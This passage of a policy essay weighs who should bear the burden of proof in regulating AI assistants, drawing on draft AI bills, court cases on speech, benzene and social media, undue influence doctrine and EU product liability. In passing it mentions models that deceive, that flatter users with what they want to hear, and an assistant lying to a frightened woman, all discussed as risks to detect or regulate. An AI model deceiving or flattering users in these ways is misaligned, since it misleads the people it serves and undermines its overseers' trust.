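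In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The statement doesn't apply to ordinary AI assistants. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The second condition is unusual, since drug companies, for example, don't have to show that the public wants a drug. Requiring public support could take account of disagreement about values in a way that requiring laboratory evidence cannot.

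Some developers now ask for rules themselves. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer Anthropic, outlines US legislation for the most advanced models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that it would require risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one. It would also let the government block training or releases. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei adds that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect companies from lawsuits.

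This may not put safety first, because although developers would have to produce evidence, a power to block a release suggests that the release goes ahead unless the government acts. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic, which leaked in October 2026, put the burden on the government more clearly. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), independent evaluators would report serious dangers to the Commerce Department, which would then have to present the evidence to a federal judge. The judge could stop a release only if the model might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do at least $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous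 model than it already was. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after similar criticism from safety advocates.

Deadlines can have the same effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require a government evaluation before release but let developers go ahead if the evaluators ran out of time. How much the requirement restrained developers would then depend on how many staff the evaluators had. The framework resembles the 1938 drug law, but its evaluators would have even less room to do what Frances Kelsey did, because they could not block a release even if they finished in time.

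OpenAI's leaders come closer to reversing the burden of proof. In a memo summarised by VandeHei and Allen, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and for laboratories to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially when they sell a single family of models, while the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. The charge has some force against any rule that makes developers pay for evidence, as drug makers do for expensive trials.

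One answer to the complaint about costs is to exempt small developers. Quartz (2026) reports that a framework Anthropic published in June would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. That resolves much of the complaint, but a certifier worried about values might object, because a small company doesn't need to train a huge model to build a companion app that profoundly changes its users.

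### Counting corrupted users

None of the eight risk categories in Wasil and colleagues' table covers changes in people's values, although the table does include a related risk, misinformation that threatens democratic institutions. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) support affirmative safety and do count "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms" among the severe harms that thresholds should prevent. The word "unwelcome" is hard to apply, since the woman in the example welcomes her new view and her brother doesn't.

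A numerical threshold needs something to count. Suppose that a trial of the assistant goes as well as any trial could. Out of 10,000 users, the assistant causes 1,000 to loosen their views about what people owe their parents, and researchers somehow know which 1,000. The law says that an assistant may corrupt the values of no more than 1 user in 1,000, which is 10 of these users. With some invented but plausible numbers, the result could look like this:

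| What counts as corruption | Users corrupted | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The user would have objected beforehand | 600 | Refuse |
| The user disowns the change afterwards | 4 | Approve |
| The assistant deceived or pressured the user | 2 | Approve |
| The assistant agreed with the user without regard for good reasons | 700 | Refuse |
| The new view is worse, because children should take in their parents | 1,000 | Refuse |
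| The new view is worse, but only if it rejects every duty to parents | 0 | Approve |

The developer has produced perfect evidence about what its assistant does, but the certifier still can't tell whether the assistant meets the limit. Making the limit ten times stricter would change the decision in two rows, but the count ranges from 0 to 1,000 depending on the criterion.

Supporters of safety first could reply that the regulator should choose what counts as harm. Regulators already do this for chemicals and drugs, and Wasil and colleagues also leave the categories and limits to regulators. This would make the view workable, but the decision would then depend mostly on the regulator's choice and much less on who bears the burden of proof.

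They could instead require a developer to pass under every serious account of corruption. That avoids choosing between the accounts, but good influences would fail too. If one account counts an influence as corrupting when the person would have objected to it beforehand, a good teacher would fail, because many students would have objected to some of what the teacher later convinced them of.

A more modest option is to apply the rule only to harms that most of the accounts recognise, such as deceiving users or exploiting a crisis. A certifier can search conversations for these harms and count them, at least roughly, so a limit of 1 in 1,000 would be meaningful. This option would still leave the problem of the honest, gentle assistant.

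Laws that try to anticipate risks before release may also obscure the harms that are hardest to quantify, according to a criticism described in *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's June framework is open to this criticism. Quartz lists its four categories as biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. An assistant that changed the values of 100 million people would not obviously fall under any of them, so a developer could satisfy a strict safety-first rule without anyone asking about values.

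### Is this just a ban?

Critics say nobody knows what a proof of safety for an AI system would look like, so demanding one amounts to banning AI. If regulators were unwilling to ban AI, they might accept thousands of pages of paperwork that only large companies could produce. Or they might ask for proof of something narrow and checkable, such as a chatbot never using a certain slur, but they would learn little from it about whether the chatbot was safe.

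The usual reply is that regulators should ask for evidence, not proof. Drug companies never prove that a drug is safe, and even Amodei, who thinks developers can make the risks of AI very small, says they can never reduce them to zero. Wasil and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence a developer might offer. Experts could check whether an AI system trained on a novice's feedback has learned to do a task correctly or only to tell the novice what he wants to hear. A developer could also show that its tools for examining a model's internal workings can distinguish deliberately deceptive models from honest ones that behave identically in tests. It could then combine such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

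This reply shows that the rule need not be a ban in principle, but it could still be one in practice, depending on the standard of proof and the quality of the evidence. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues thought that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety. Some people accept that a strict rule would stop development for a long time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that getting the risk from superintelligent AI very low would take many years of slowdown, and wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

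For value corruption, the reply helps only with the factual question of whether an assistant changed its users' values. A lower standard of proof makes it easier to show that it did not, but does not make it easier to show that a change was harmless.

### Precaution against refusal

Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because every option carries some risk of serious harm. A regulator who delays a drug protects some patients from side effects but leaves others without treatment. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

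The objection applies to AI assistants too. If the certifier refuses to certify an assistant, some people may lose the only patient listener they have. Others may keep prejudices they would have dropped after talking them over with it. Refusing certification favours the values people already hold, so it is not a neutral choice.

Defenders of the principle have replied by defining more carefully when it applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits his version to realistic threats where decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond the safest option's worst outcome, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. Daniel Steel, also a philosopher, adds a requirement of consistency: a standard of evidence and harm that justifies a precaution must not also count against it. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophic risks.

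These replies make the principle defensible for some AI risks. Someone who thinks that a new model might help to kill millions of people can reasonably consider a few months' delay a minor loss. The replies help less in the case of the ageing parents. Many users care a great deal about what they would gain from the assistant, so Gardiner's conditions don't hold. Under Steel's test, the certifier would have to ask whether weak evidence that the assistant erodes a duty justifies refusal when equally weak evidence suggests that refusal would leave some people with needless guilt. The certifier can't rank those two harms without taking a side in the family's argument. If the assistant had instead lied to a frightened woman about her father's health, the certifier could demand that the developer fix the lying before release, and hardly anyone would lose anything worth having.

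## The view that those who would restrict must show harm

On this view, a developer may release an AI system unless someone shows that it does harm. Whoever wants to restrict the system, whether a regulator or a worried relative, carries the burdens of production and persuasion. The assistant in the ageing-parents example would therefore get its certificate.

Supporters start from a general presumption of liberty. John Stuart Mill wrote in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that people who want a restriction are supposed to carry the burden of proof. Most of what people do in a day would stop if they first had to show that it was harmless. Someone who wants to stop an activity usually has a particular complaint about it, so it is reasonable to ask them for evidence.

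### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, applied this presumption to technology in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). The phrase means people may by default try out new technologies and business models, and governments should step in beforehand only if there is a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Society deals with other problems as they appear, through lawsuits, competition and new habits.

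Thierer's favourite example is the commercial internet. In its 1997 framework for electronic commerce, the Clinton administration said that governments should avoid undue restrictions and let private companies lead. Thierer credits this policy with much of the success of American internet companies. The founders of the first search engines did not have to show that they would do no harm to newspapers or people's attention spans, and it is hard to see how they could have shown it.

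The argument also concerns losses that are hard to see. If a certifier approves a harmful assistant, its victims may turn up in court or in the newspapers, but if the certifier refuses a good one, the people it would have helped never find out what they missed. Officials who hear only from the victims will tend to refuse too often. This is a good reason to expect a bias, but we can't infer from it how much people lose from any particular refusal.

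Thierer makes an exception for harms that are tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. An engineered pandemic would qualify, but value corruption generally would not, because it is gradual and intangible, and people dispute whether it is a harm.

### The state as a judge of values

Where values are disputed, supporters also argue that a government would need an official view about which changes of mind are corrupt before it could restrict an assistant for corrupting its users. They think the power to decide this is more dangerous than the assistant.

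In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) compares a chatbot under government control to a Soviet library whose books officials could rewrite quickly and silently. Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, notes that Chinese developers already train their models on data vetted by the Communist Party. He asks American conservatives and liberals to imagine their opponents writing the rules.

His legal argument relies on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech and which courts have read to include a right to receive ideas. In the 1960s, a federal law let the post office withhold communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, who wanted his copy of the *Peking Review*, challenged the law, and in 1965 the Supreme Court struck down even this small obstacle without asking whether the magazine would be bad for him. By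 the same reasoning, the woman in the example has a right to talk to her assistant and change her mind, whatever her brother thinks.

This argument's force depends on the criterion. It is strong against an objective standard, because officials would need a position on what children owe their parents. It is much weaker against a rule about deception. An official can find that an assistant lied to a frightened woman about her father's health without taking a view on elder care, and courts routinely make similar findings in fraud cases. Tests based on what the user herself would endorse fall in between, because she supplies the values but officials still have to decide whether to believe her earlier or her later self.

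### Violent video games

American courts apply a strict version of this view to laws that restrict speech because of its content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling or renting certain violent video games to minors. Seven of the nine justices voted against the law, two of them mainly because of its imprecise wording. The other five, who formed the majority, applied a test called strict scrutiny, which required California to identify an actual problem and show that restricting speech was necessary to solve it.

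California conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to minors. It asked the Court to accept the legislature's prediction of harm, which rested on competing psychological studies. Justice Antonin Scalia refused, writing that California "bears the risk of uncertainty" and so ambiguous proof was not enough.

Scalia also thought the evidence was weak. Most of the studies showed only correlations, and the effects were small. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore." Craig Anderson, the psychologist California mainly relied on, had testified that the effects were about as large as those of violence on television, and had accepted that Bugs Bunny cartoons produced the same effects. California did not restrict cartoons, and it let any parent, aunt or uncle give a child the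 games, so Scalia doubted that the state was pursuing the aim it claimed.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, also applied strict scrutiny but read the research differently. He cited studies that followed young people over time in Germany, Japan and the United States and linked violent games to later aggression. He also cited experiments that randomly assigned people to violent or nonviolent games. The American Academy of Pediatrics had concluded that heavy exposure could increase physical aggression in as little as three months.

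Breyer admitted that experts disagreed and that he lacked the expertise to say who was right. He thought the Court should therefore defer to the elected legislature, especially because the law only stopped minors from buying the games without an adult's help. Scalia could not see how Breyer could uphold the law after admitting that he didn't know whether the studies were right. Much of their disagreement was about which side should lose when the studies conflict.

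Better studies might not have saved the law. Scalia wrote that proving the games made minors aggressive "would at least be a beginning." He added that the Court had "no business passing judgment" on whether the games corrupt the young or harm their moral development. So the majority did not settle what counts as harm, and the games stayed on sale. A state that restricted the ageing-parents assistant would face the same difficulty, however good its trial data.

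The burden is far lighter for some other material. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Court upheld a ban on selling certain sexual material to minors, and asked only whether it was rational for the legislature to believe the material was harmful. Breyer pointed out that, oddly, a state could stop a 13-year-old from buying a magazine with a nude photograph, but not a game in which the player tortures and kills someone. How much a state has to prove therefore depends on how judges classify the material before they weigh the evidence of harm.

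*Brown* also offers a model for certification without a ban. The game industry already rated its own products, from Early Childhood to Adults Only, and the majority thought this met most of parents' needs. Breyer was less convinced, because 20 percent of people under 17 could still buy games rated for those aged 17 and over, and nearly half could at one large chain. Voluntary certification of AI assistants could work similarly. A private certifier could withhold its label without proving harm, because people could still use the assistant.

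### Benzene and significant risk

Regulators can face a lighter burden when no speech is involved. Benzene, an industrial chemical, causes leukaemia at high doses. In 1978, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little direct evidence about the risk at 10 parts per million. Instead, it in effect adopted the safety-first view. Its policy was to presume that no dose of a carcinogen is safe unless someone clearly proves otherwise, and to set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet.

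In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit. No opinion had a majority, but four justices concluded that the agency must first find a significant risk in the workplace. Three of the four added that the agency had to show such a risk was more likely than not.

Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote for these justices, tried to keep the burden manageable. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour. OSHA did not have to calculate the exact probability, reach scientific certainty or wait for deaths. If reputable scientists supported its assumptions, it could err on the side of overprotecting workers. It could also monitor workers whose exposure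 was below the limit and tighten the rule if the limit proved too high.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three colleagues, objected that the decision made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. OSHA eventually met its burden of proof and restored the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, but workers had spent nine more years under the old limit.

A certifier could use Stevens's approach when the facts are in doubt. It could assume, for example, that an assistant changes its users' views as much as the most worrying reputable study suggests. But erring on the side of caution requires people to agree on which side is cautious, and the woman and her brother don't.

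Montana has since written a stricter burden into law. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires any government restriction on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The wording resembles strict scrutiny, but it covers the use of computers as well as speech, so it might protect an AI system even if courts decided that the system's output was not speech. However, lawyers could argue about whether a use is still "lawful" once the state has banned it, and a Montana statute cannot bind Congress or other states.

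### Are a chatbot's words speech?

Whether the test in *Brown* applies to AI depends largely on whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. The first American court to face that question did not settle it. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies after her teenage son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the lawsuit.

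In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the case continue. According to Courthouse News, she wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech." (An LLM, or large language model, is the AI system that generates a chatbot's text.) She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech, although a report carried by MTSU notes that she added "at this stage." She also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive what the chatbot produced. FIRE, an American free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The parties settled before any court gave a final answer.

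A state that restricts output because of its content must usually pass strict scrutiny if the output is protected speech, but usually needs only a rational basis if it is not. Someone who sues, as Garcia did, must still prove her case, including that the chatbot caused the harm.

Lyons (2026) argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that many chatbot outputs easily qualify for protection. Courts already protect computer code, recipes and instruction manuals, and they have never required a human author. They protected video games even though a player's choices help determine what the game's characters do. Lyons also stresses the interests of listeners, such as a tenant who asks a chatbot about her legal rights.

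Barthold agrees about listeners, and he compares developers to newspaper editors because developers choose the training data, the objectives and what the model refuses to do. When Google's image generator produced pictures of Black Nazis in 2024, people blamed Google, and Google changed the generator. He doesn't think it helps to call a chatbot a product and regulate its safety, because a book is a product too.

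On the other side, Conway relied on a 2024 question from Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a human being has really made an expressive choice if a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that chatbots increasingly cause real-world harm and that courts should hold their makers accountable. The dispute has continued in another lawsuit, described in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University, and argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

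These positions are closer than they look. A court could treat most of a chatbot's answers as speech and still hold its developer liable for helping someone plan a shooting, just as the law protects books and punishes fraud. The argument from the listener seems the strongest for protection because it doesn't depend on finding an author. It clearly covers a woman who wants to hear arguments about what she owes her parents, but it less clearly covers a company's decision to train an assistant to agree with her.

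### Social media laws for minors

Courts have faced a similar problem with laws that limit minors' use of social media. What a state has to show depends mainly on how the judge classifies the law:

| The law | What the state must show | If the studies conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts protected speech because of its content | The restriction is necessary to serve a compelling interest | The state usually loses |
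| Restricts protected speech regardless of its content | The law serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary | The legislature's reasonable prediction may be enough |
| Does not restrict protected speech | Very little, unless the challenger shows that the law is irrational | The state usually wins |

Most of these cases begin with a company or trade group asking a judge to block a law before trial. The challenger has to show that it will probably win, but judges assess its chances by asking who would carry the burden of proof at trial, so the classification matters from the start.

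In August 2026, Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, refused to block a state law against sending minors personalised feeds without parental consent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports Davila's reasoning that a platform expresses a value judgment when it moderates content, for example by removing posts about self-harm, but not when it personalises a feed by predicting that a child will watch another cat video. He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. On that reasoning, California did not have to prove harm to the standard that its video game law failed to meet.

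An assistant that agrees with whatever its user said last is a mirror in much the same sense. Barthold could correctly reply that the assistant's developer chose the training that made it agreeable, but the developer may have had no opinion about elder care, just as the video platform had no opinion about cats.

In October, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, let Florida enforce a ban on children under 14 using social media with addictive features. The court found that the law does not regulate content, according to The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026). It also lifted an order blocking Georgia's age-verification law. Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law* (2026) reports that NetChoice, a technology trade group, had not shown it would probably win.

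A Nebraska judge reached a more mixed result in June. MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) reports that he blocked requirements for age verification and parental consent, which he thought would probably violate the rights of users and companies. He left in place a requirement to give parents a dashboard to monitor their children's messages. NetChoice appealed that part of the ruling in July, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Wants Court To Block Nebraska Minor-Monitoring Law* (2026).

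The Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, was more sympathetic to parental consent requirements. ABC News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids’ use of social media restored* (2026) reports that in June the court restored an Ohio law requiring parental consent for children under 16. In Masnick and Gellis's *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, Mike Masnick complains that the majority opened with cherry-picked horror stories and ignored substantial contrary evidence. If he is right, the court required much less proof from Ohio than Scalia had required from California. MediaPost's *NetChoice Seeks New Hearing On Ohio Social Media Law* (2026) reports that NetChoice asked the court in July to reconsider its "egregiously wrong" decision. MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026) reports that in late August an appeals court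 revived NetChoice's attempt to block a Tennessee law requiring parental consent for users under 18.

These cases concern children, and a state would probably find it harder to restrict what adults may discuss with an assistant. They suggest that laws about how a product works are easier to defend than laws about what it persuades people to believe. A legislature worried about value corruption might therefore limit personalisation or time spent with an assistant. But time is a poor proxy for value corruption, because someone can spend an hour a day with an assistant without changing her values, or change them after one conversation.

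### Proving harm from outside

Critics object that outsiders often can't get the evidence they need, because the developer holds the logs. Researchers can sometimes recruit their own volunteers, as they did in the experiment with strict and lenient chatbots, but smaller effects are hard to detect. Suppose that over six months, 10 percent of people would loosen their views about duties to parents without the assistant, and 12 percent would with it. A trial with 500 people in each group would have only about a one-in-six chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to raise that chance to 80 percent. Yet if 10 million people used the assistant, about 200,000 more of them would loosen their views than would have without it.

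Supporters can answer this objection by requiring developers to share data while still making objectors carry the burden of persuasion. The EU's new product-liability rules, for example, include a duty to disclose evidence. Disclosure would help with the factual question if companies did not fight the disclosure rules too, but it would not help objectors show that the 200,000 people were worse off.

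### Approval is also a choice

Critics also deny that approval is neutral, because a government that approves the assistant by default has decided that, while doubt remains, the woman's family should bear the risk that she has lost something important. Supporters reply that allowing an influence is different from imposing one. The woman can stop using the assistant, argue with it or switch to a competitor's, but she cannot opt out of a ban.

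This is a fair distinction, but it depends on users having real alternatives. If the major developers all train their assistants to please people, switching won't make much difference. Barthold fears that a government could silently rewrite what a chatbot tells millions of people, but he also stresses that developers already shape what their models say, so a developer could do the same. A developer's power is less frightening than a government's, because it can't send anyone to prison and it has competitors, but it can still influence users' judgment when the state stays out.

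### Users who never complain

Permissionless innovation depends on people noticing harm after a product's release. A worker with leukaemia knows that something is wrong, and a grieving mother can go to court. But someone whose values an AI assistant has changed may be happy and might rate the assistant highly. Her brother might complain, but he would struggle to show that the company had injured him in a way a court would recognise.

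Supporters can reply that her silence is evidence in the assistant's favour. They can say that she is an adult who knows her own life, and that they don't want governments to have the power to treat contented people as victims. That reply works if corruption means a change that the person would disown afterwards. On the other accounts, her silence is much weaker evidence, because her earlier self can no longer complain and someone who has been manipulated may not know it. A system that waits for complaints therefore tends to apply the later-self test in practice, even if nobody has argued for it.

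## The view that the burden should shift once warning signs are shown

Each of the views so far puts the whole burden on one side, but a compromise divides it. Objectors go first, but they only have to show certain warning signs, such as an assistant discouraging its users from talking to their families. The certifier then presumes that the assistant is harmful, and the developer has to rebut the presumption or go without a certificate. If nobody shows any of the signs, the certifier approves the assistant.

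Supporters think shifting the burden this way asks each side for evidence it can plausibly get. A worried brother may notice something odd, and the developer can then search its records, but it could never finish answering every possible suspicion in advance. A lot then depends on which signs count. Courts have been choosing such signs for well over a century, in disputes about people who gave away property under someone else's influence.

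### Miss Allcard's railway stock

In 1868, a London vicar introduced a 26-year-old woman named Allcard to the Sisters of the Poor, an Anglican sisterhood. She joined, promised poverty and obedience, and gave the Mother Superior large sums of money and railway stock inherited from her father. In 1879 she left to become a Roman Catholic, and in 1885 she sued for the value of her gifts. Allen's *Allcard v Skinner* (2022) traces how the judges dealt with her claim.

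Her values had changed twice, once on her way into the sisterhood and once on her way out, so it mattered which point in her life the judges looked at. Justice Kekewich, who heard the case first, gave most weight to the time when she learned about the sisterhood's rules. He thought she had accepted them intelligently, with advice from her brother, a barrister, and he dismissed the claim. The Court of Appeal looked instead at her condition when she made the gifts. By then, she could not seek outside advice without the Mother Superior's consent. The appeal judges found no excessive pressure, and they accepted that the Mother Superior had not used the gifts for her own gain. They presumed undue influence all the same. (Allcard still lost, because a majority thought she had waited too long to sue.)

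The Court of Appeal did not need to decide whether life in the sisterhood had been good for her. Lord Justice Bowen wrote that people in the grip of religious feeling are "perfectly free to act upon it" when they dispose of their property. He was troubled by a recipient who dominates the giver and benefits from the gift, when the giver has had no full and free chance to get outside advice.

### How courts infer that someone's will was not free

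The leading modern English case is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001). It combined eight appeals about wives who had put up their share of the family home as security for their husbands' debts and later said they had signed under their husbands' undue influence. Lord Nicholls explained that influence is undue if it would be unfair to treat the resulting consent as an expression of the person's free will. He thought undue influence could not be defined more precisely.

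Nobody can observe whether a will was free, so courts use proxies. Lord Nicholls set out the steps:

1. The complainant proves that she placed trust and confidence in the other person, or that the other person had gained ascendancy over her. For some relationships, such as doctor and patient or solicitor and client, the court presumes this influence and will not hear evidence against it.
2. She proves that the transaction calls for explanation, because the relationship does not readily account for it.
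3. The court may then infer that the other person abused the influence, unless he produces satisfactory evidence that he did not.
4. He can try to rebut the inference, for instance by showing that she took independent advice. The worse the transaction was for her, the better his explanation has to be.

The second step limits when the law presumes undue influence. Lord Nicholls thought people would rightly ridicule the law if it did so every time a child gave a parent a Christmas present. The presumption is easier to justify when someone gives away nearly everything they own.

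An 1881 case shows how the default works. A father in debt had persuaded his children to mortgage their future inheritance to help him. Nobody had direct evidence that he had pressured them, but they were still partly under his control and knew nothing of business. The court therefore expected him to explain himself, and when he never appeared, the children won.

English and American courts differ on which burden moves. In England, only the burden of production moves. Lord Nicholls insisted that the complainant still has to prove her case on the whole of the evidence, and that an unanswered inference is one way to do so. In most American states, the other side has to persuade the court that there was no undue influence. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the complainant therefore loses in England and wins in most of the United States. Anyone who proposes this compromise for AI has to choose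 between the two rules. If the developer answers a warning sign with a decent but inconclusive study, the certifier approves the assistant under the English rule and refuses it under the American one.

The evidence used in rebuttal is a proxy too. As Lord Nicholls pointed out, a person can fully understand a gift and still make it under someone's influence. In the High Court of Australia's *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), a woman had moved to Australia to marry a wealthy man and relied on him for everything. Shortly before the wedding, he told her that it would not go ahead unless she signed a prenuptial agreement. She signed against the advice of an independent solicitor, and the court later set the agreement aside. *Reconsidering Independent Advice* (Maher and Puttick, 2020) notes that lawyers had generally regarded independent advice as a defence to many such claims, and that the decision apparently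 changes this. The court based its decision on actual pressure, not on a presumption, but the case shows how little good advice may help someone who sees no alternative.

### What the presumption does in practice

Isolation is a common warning sign. Spivack (2010), in *The Testamentary Doctrine of Undue Influence*, recounts a Pennsylvania case in which a man who did chores for an elderly woman became the only person she saw much of. Within months, she had given him power of attorney at his suggestion and made a new will leaving him almost everything.

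*Toward a New Generation of “Caregiver Statutes”* (McWilliam, 2024) describes how a handful of American states presume undue influence whenever someone leaves property to a caregiver, without requiring evidence of this kind. This makes the claimant's burden easy to meet, because it is much easier to prove that someone was a caregiver than to reconstruct a relationship after one of the two people has died. The presumption also applies to devoted caregivers whom the dead person sincerely wanted to reward, and most academic critics have complained that this limits people's freedom to leave their property as they wish.

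California has gone further than most states. It has special presumptions for gifts to caregivers and to lawyers who draft wills, and it allows double damages and legal fees if someone used undue influence in bad faith. In the ACTEC Foundation podcast *The New Undue Influence*, the law professors David Horton and Reid Weisbord describe how they examined 6,817 California probate and trust matters to see what difference these laws make. They found 175 undue influence cases, 100 of which relied on one of the new laws. Only nine reached a verdict. Eight of those were trials without a jury, and the alleged influencer won every time.

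Another 121 cases settled, and in 57 of them Horton and Weisbord could compare the settlement with what the claimant would have received by winning. According to a review of their draft in Jotwell, an online law journal, claimants who used only the traditional doctrine got an average of 31.5 percent of what they could have won, and those who used the new laws got 51.9 percent. So the laws seem to work mostly by strengthening claimants in negotiations. The study can't isolate the effect of the presumptions, though, because double damages also frighten defendants, and people with stronger cases may be more likely to invoke the new laws.

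### When the influence comes from software

Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, ask how the doctrine of undue influence could apply to AI. AI services raise the same worry about influence because they offer expertise and personal attention, but courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between humans. An AI system is not sentient and pursues purposes people set for it.

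*Allcard* suggests a partial answer. Lord Justice Cotton thought the court could step in on grounds of public policy, to stop people from abusing influential relationships, even if the recipient had done nothing wrong. If a court doesn't have to find a guilty mind, it may not matter much that the assistant has no mind, and the court could simply hold the developer responsible for the assistant's influence. The relationship of trust might not be hard to show either. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, argues that companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, and that such systems cultivate the trust and vulnerability on which fiduciary law depends. (Fiduciary law governs people, such as trustees, who must act in someone else's interests.)

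The second step is harder because undue influence cases concern a transaction, such as a gift or a mortgage, which a court can compare with what people ordinarily do and then undo. The doctrine would fit well if an assistant persuaded a lonely user to leave her house to the assistant's developer in her will. But the woman in the ageing-parents example has transferred nothing. The developer gains no more from a daughter who visits her father on Sundays than from one who takes him in, and a court could not restore the woman's earlier opinion.

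### Defective products

Product liability is closer to certification because it deals with companies and technical evidence. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products, including software, that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. Article 10 requires a person seeking compensation to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

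Several presumptions make this easier:

| What the court finds | What it presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
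| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| The claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, but shows that it is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The duty to disclose begins once the claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can limit what the developer hands over and protect its trade secrets. A developer that refuses to hand over relevant conversation logs would risk having to prove that its product was not defective.

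The rule on excessive difficulty is probably the most useful for AI, because it applies when a case is technically or scientifically complex and disclosure has not helped enough. The claimant then has to show only that a defect is likely. This lowers the standard of proof considerably in some European countries, including Germany, where a civil judge normally has to be convinced that a claim is true. It makes little difference where the ordinary civil standard is "more likely than not", since a claimant who shows that a defect is likely has nearly met that standard already.

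The company may rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with existing scientific knowledge. That defence could matter for an assistant whose effects take years to appear. It is weaker for a developer that keeps control of its product through updates, because the developer must also prove that the defect remained undiscoverable while it had that control.

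Before this directive, judges had to work out for themselves how far they could rely on warning signs. In France, a man received three doses of a hepatitis B vaccine between December 1998 and July 1999, developed symptoms that August, and was later diagnosed with multiple sclerosis. Medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. In its *Sanofi Pasteur* ruling of 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a national court could still find a defect and a causal link if the circumstantial evidence was serious, specific and consistent. Such evidence could include the illness starting soon after the injections, the patient having no personal or family history of it, and many similar cases. But the Court did not allow a rule that such facts always count as proof. Judges had to weigh them in each case, and the burden of proof stayed with the patient.

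A certifier could look for similar signs in an assistant's users: a change of view soon after they start using it, no earlier drift in that direction, and many similar reports. These would be evidence that the assistant caused the change. But the certifier would also have to decide whether the change was bad for the users, a question the French courts did not face with multiple sclerosis.

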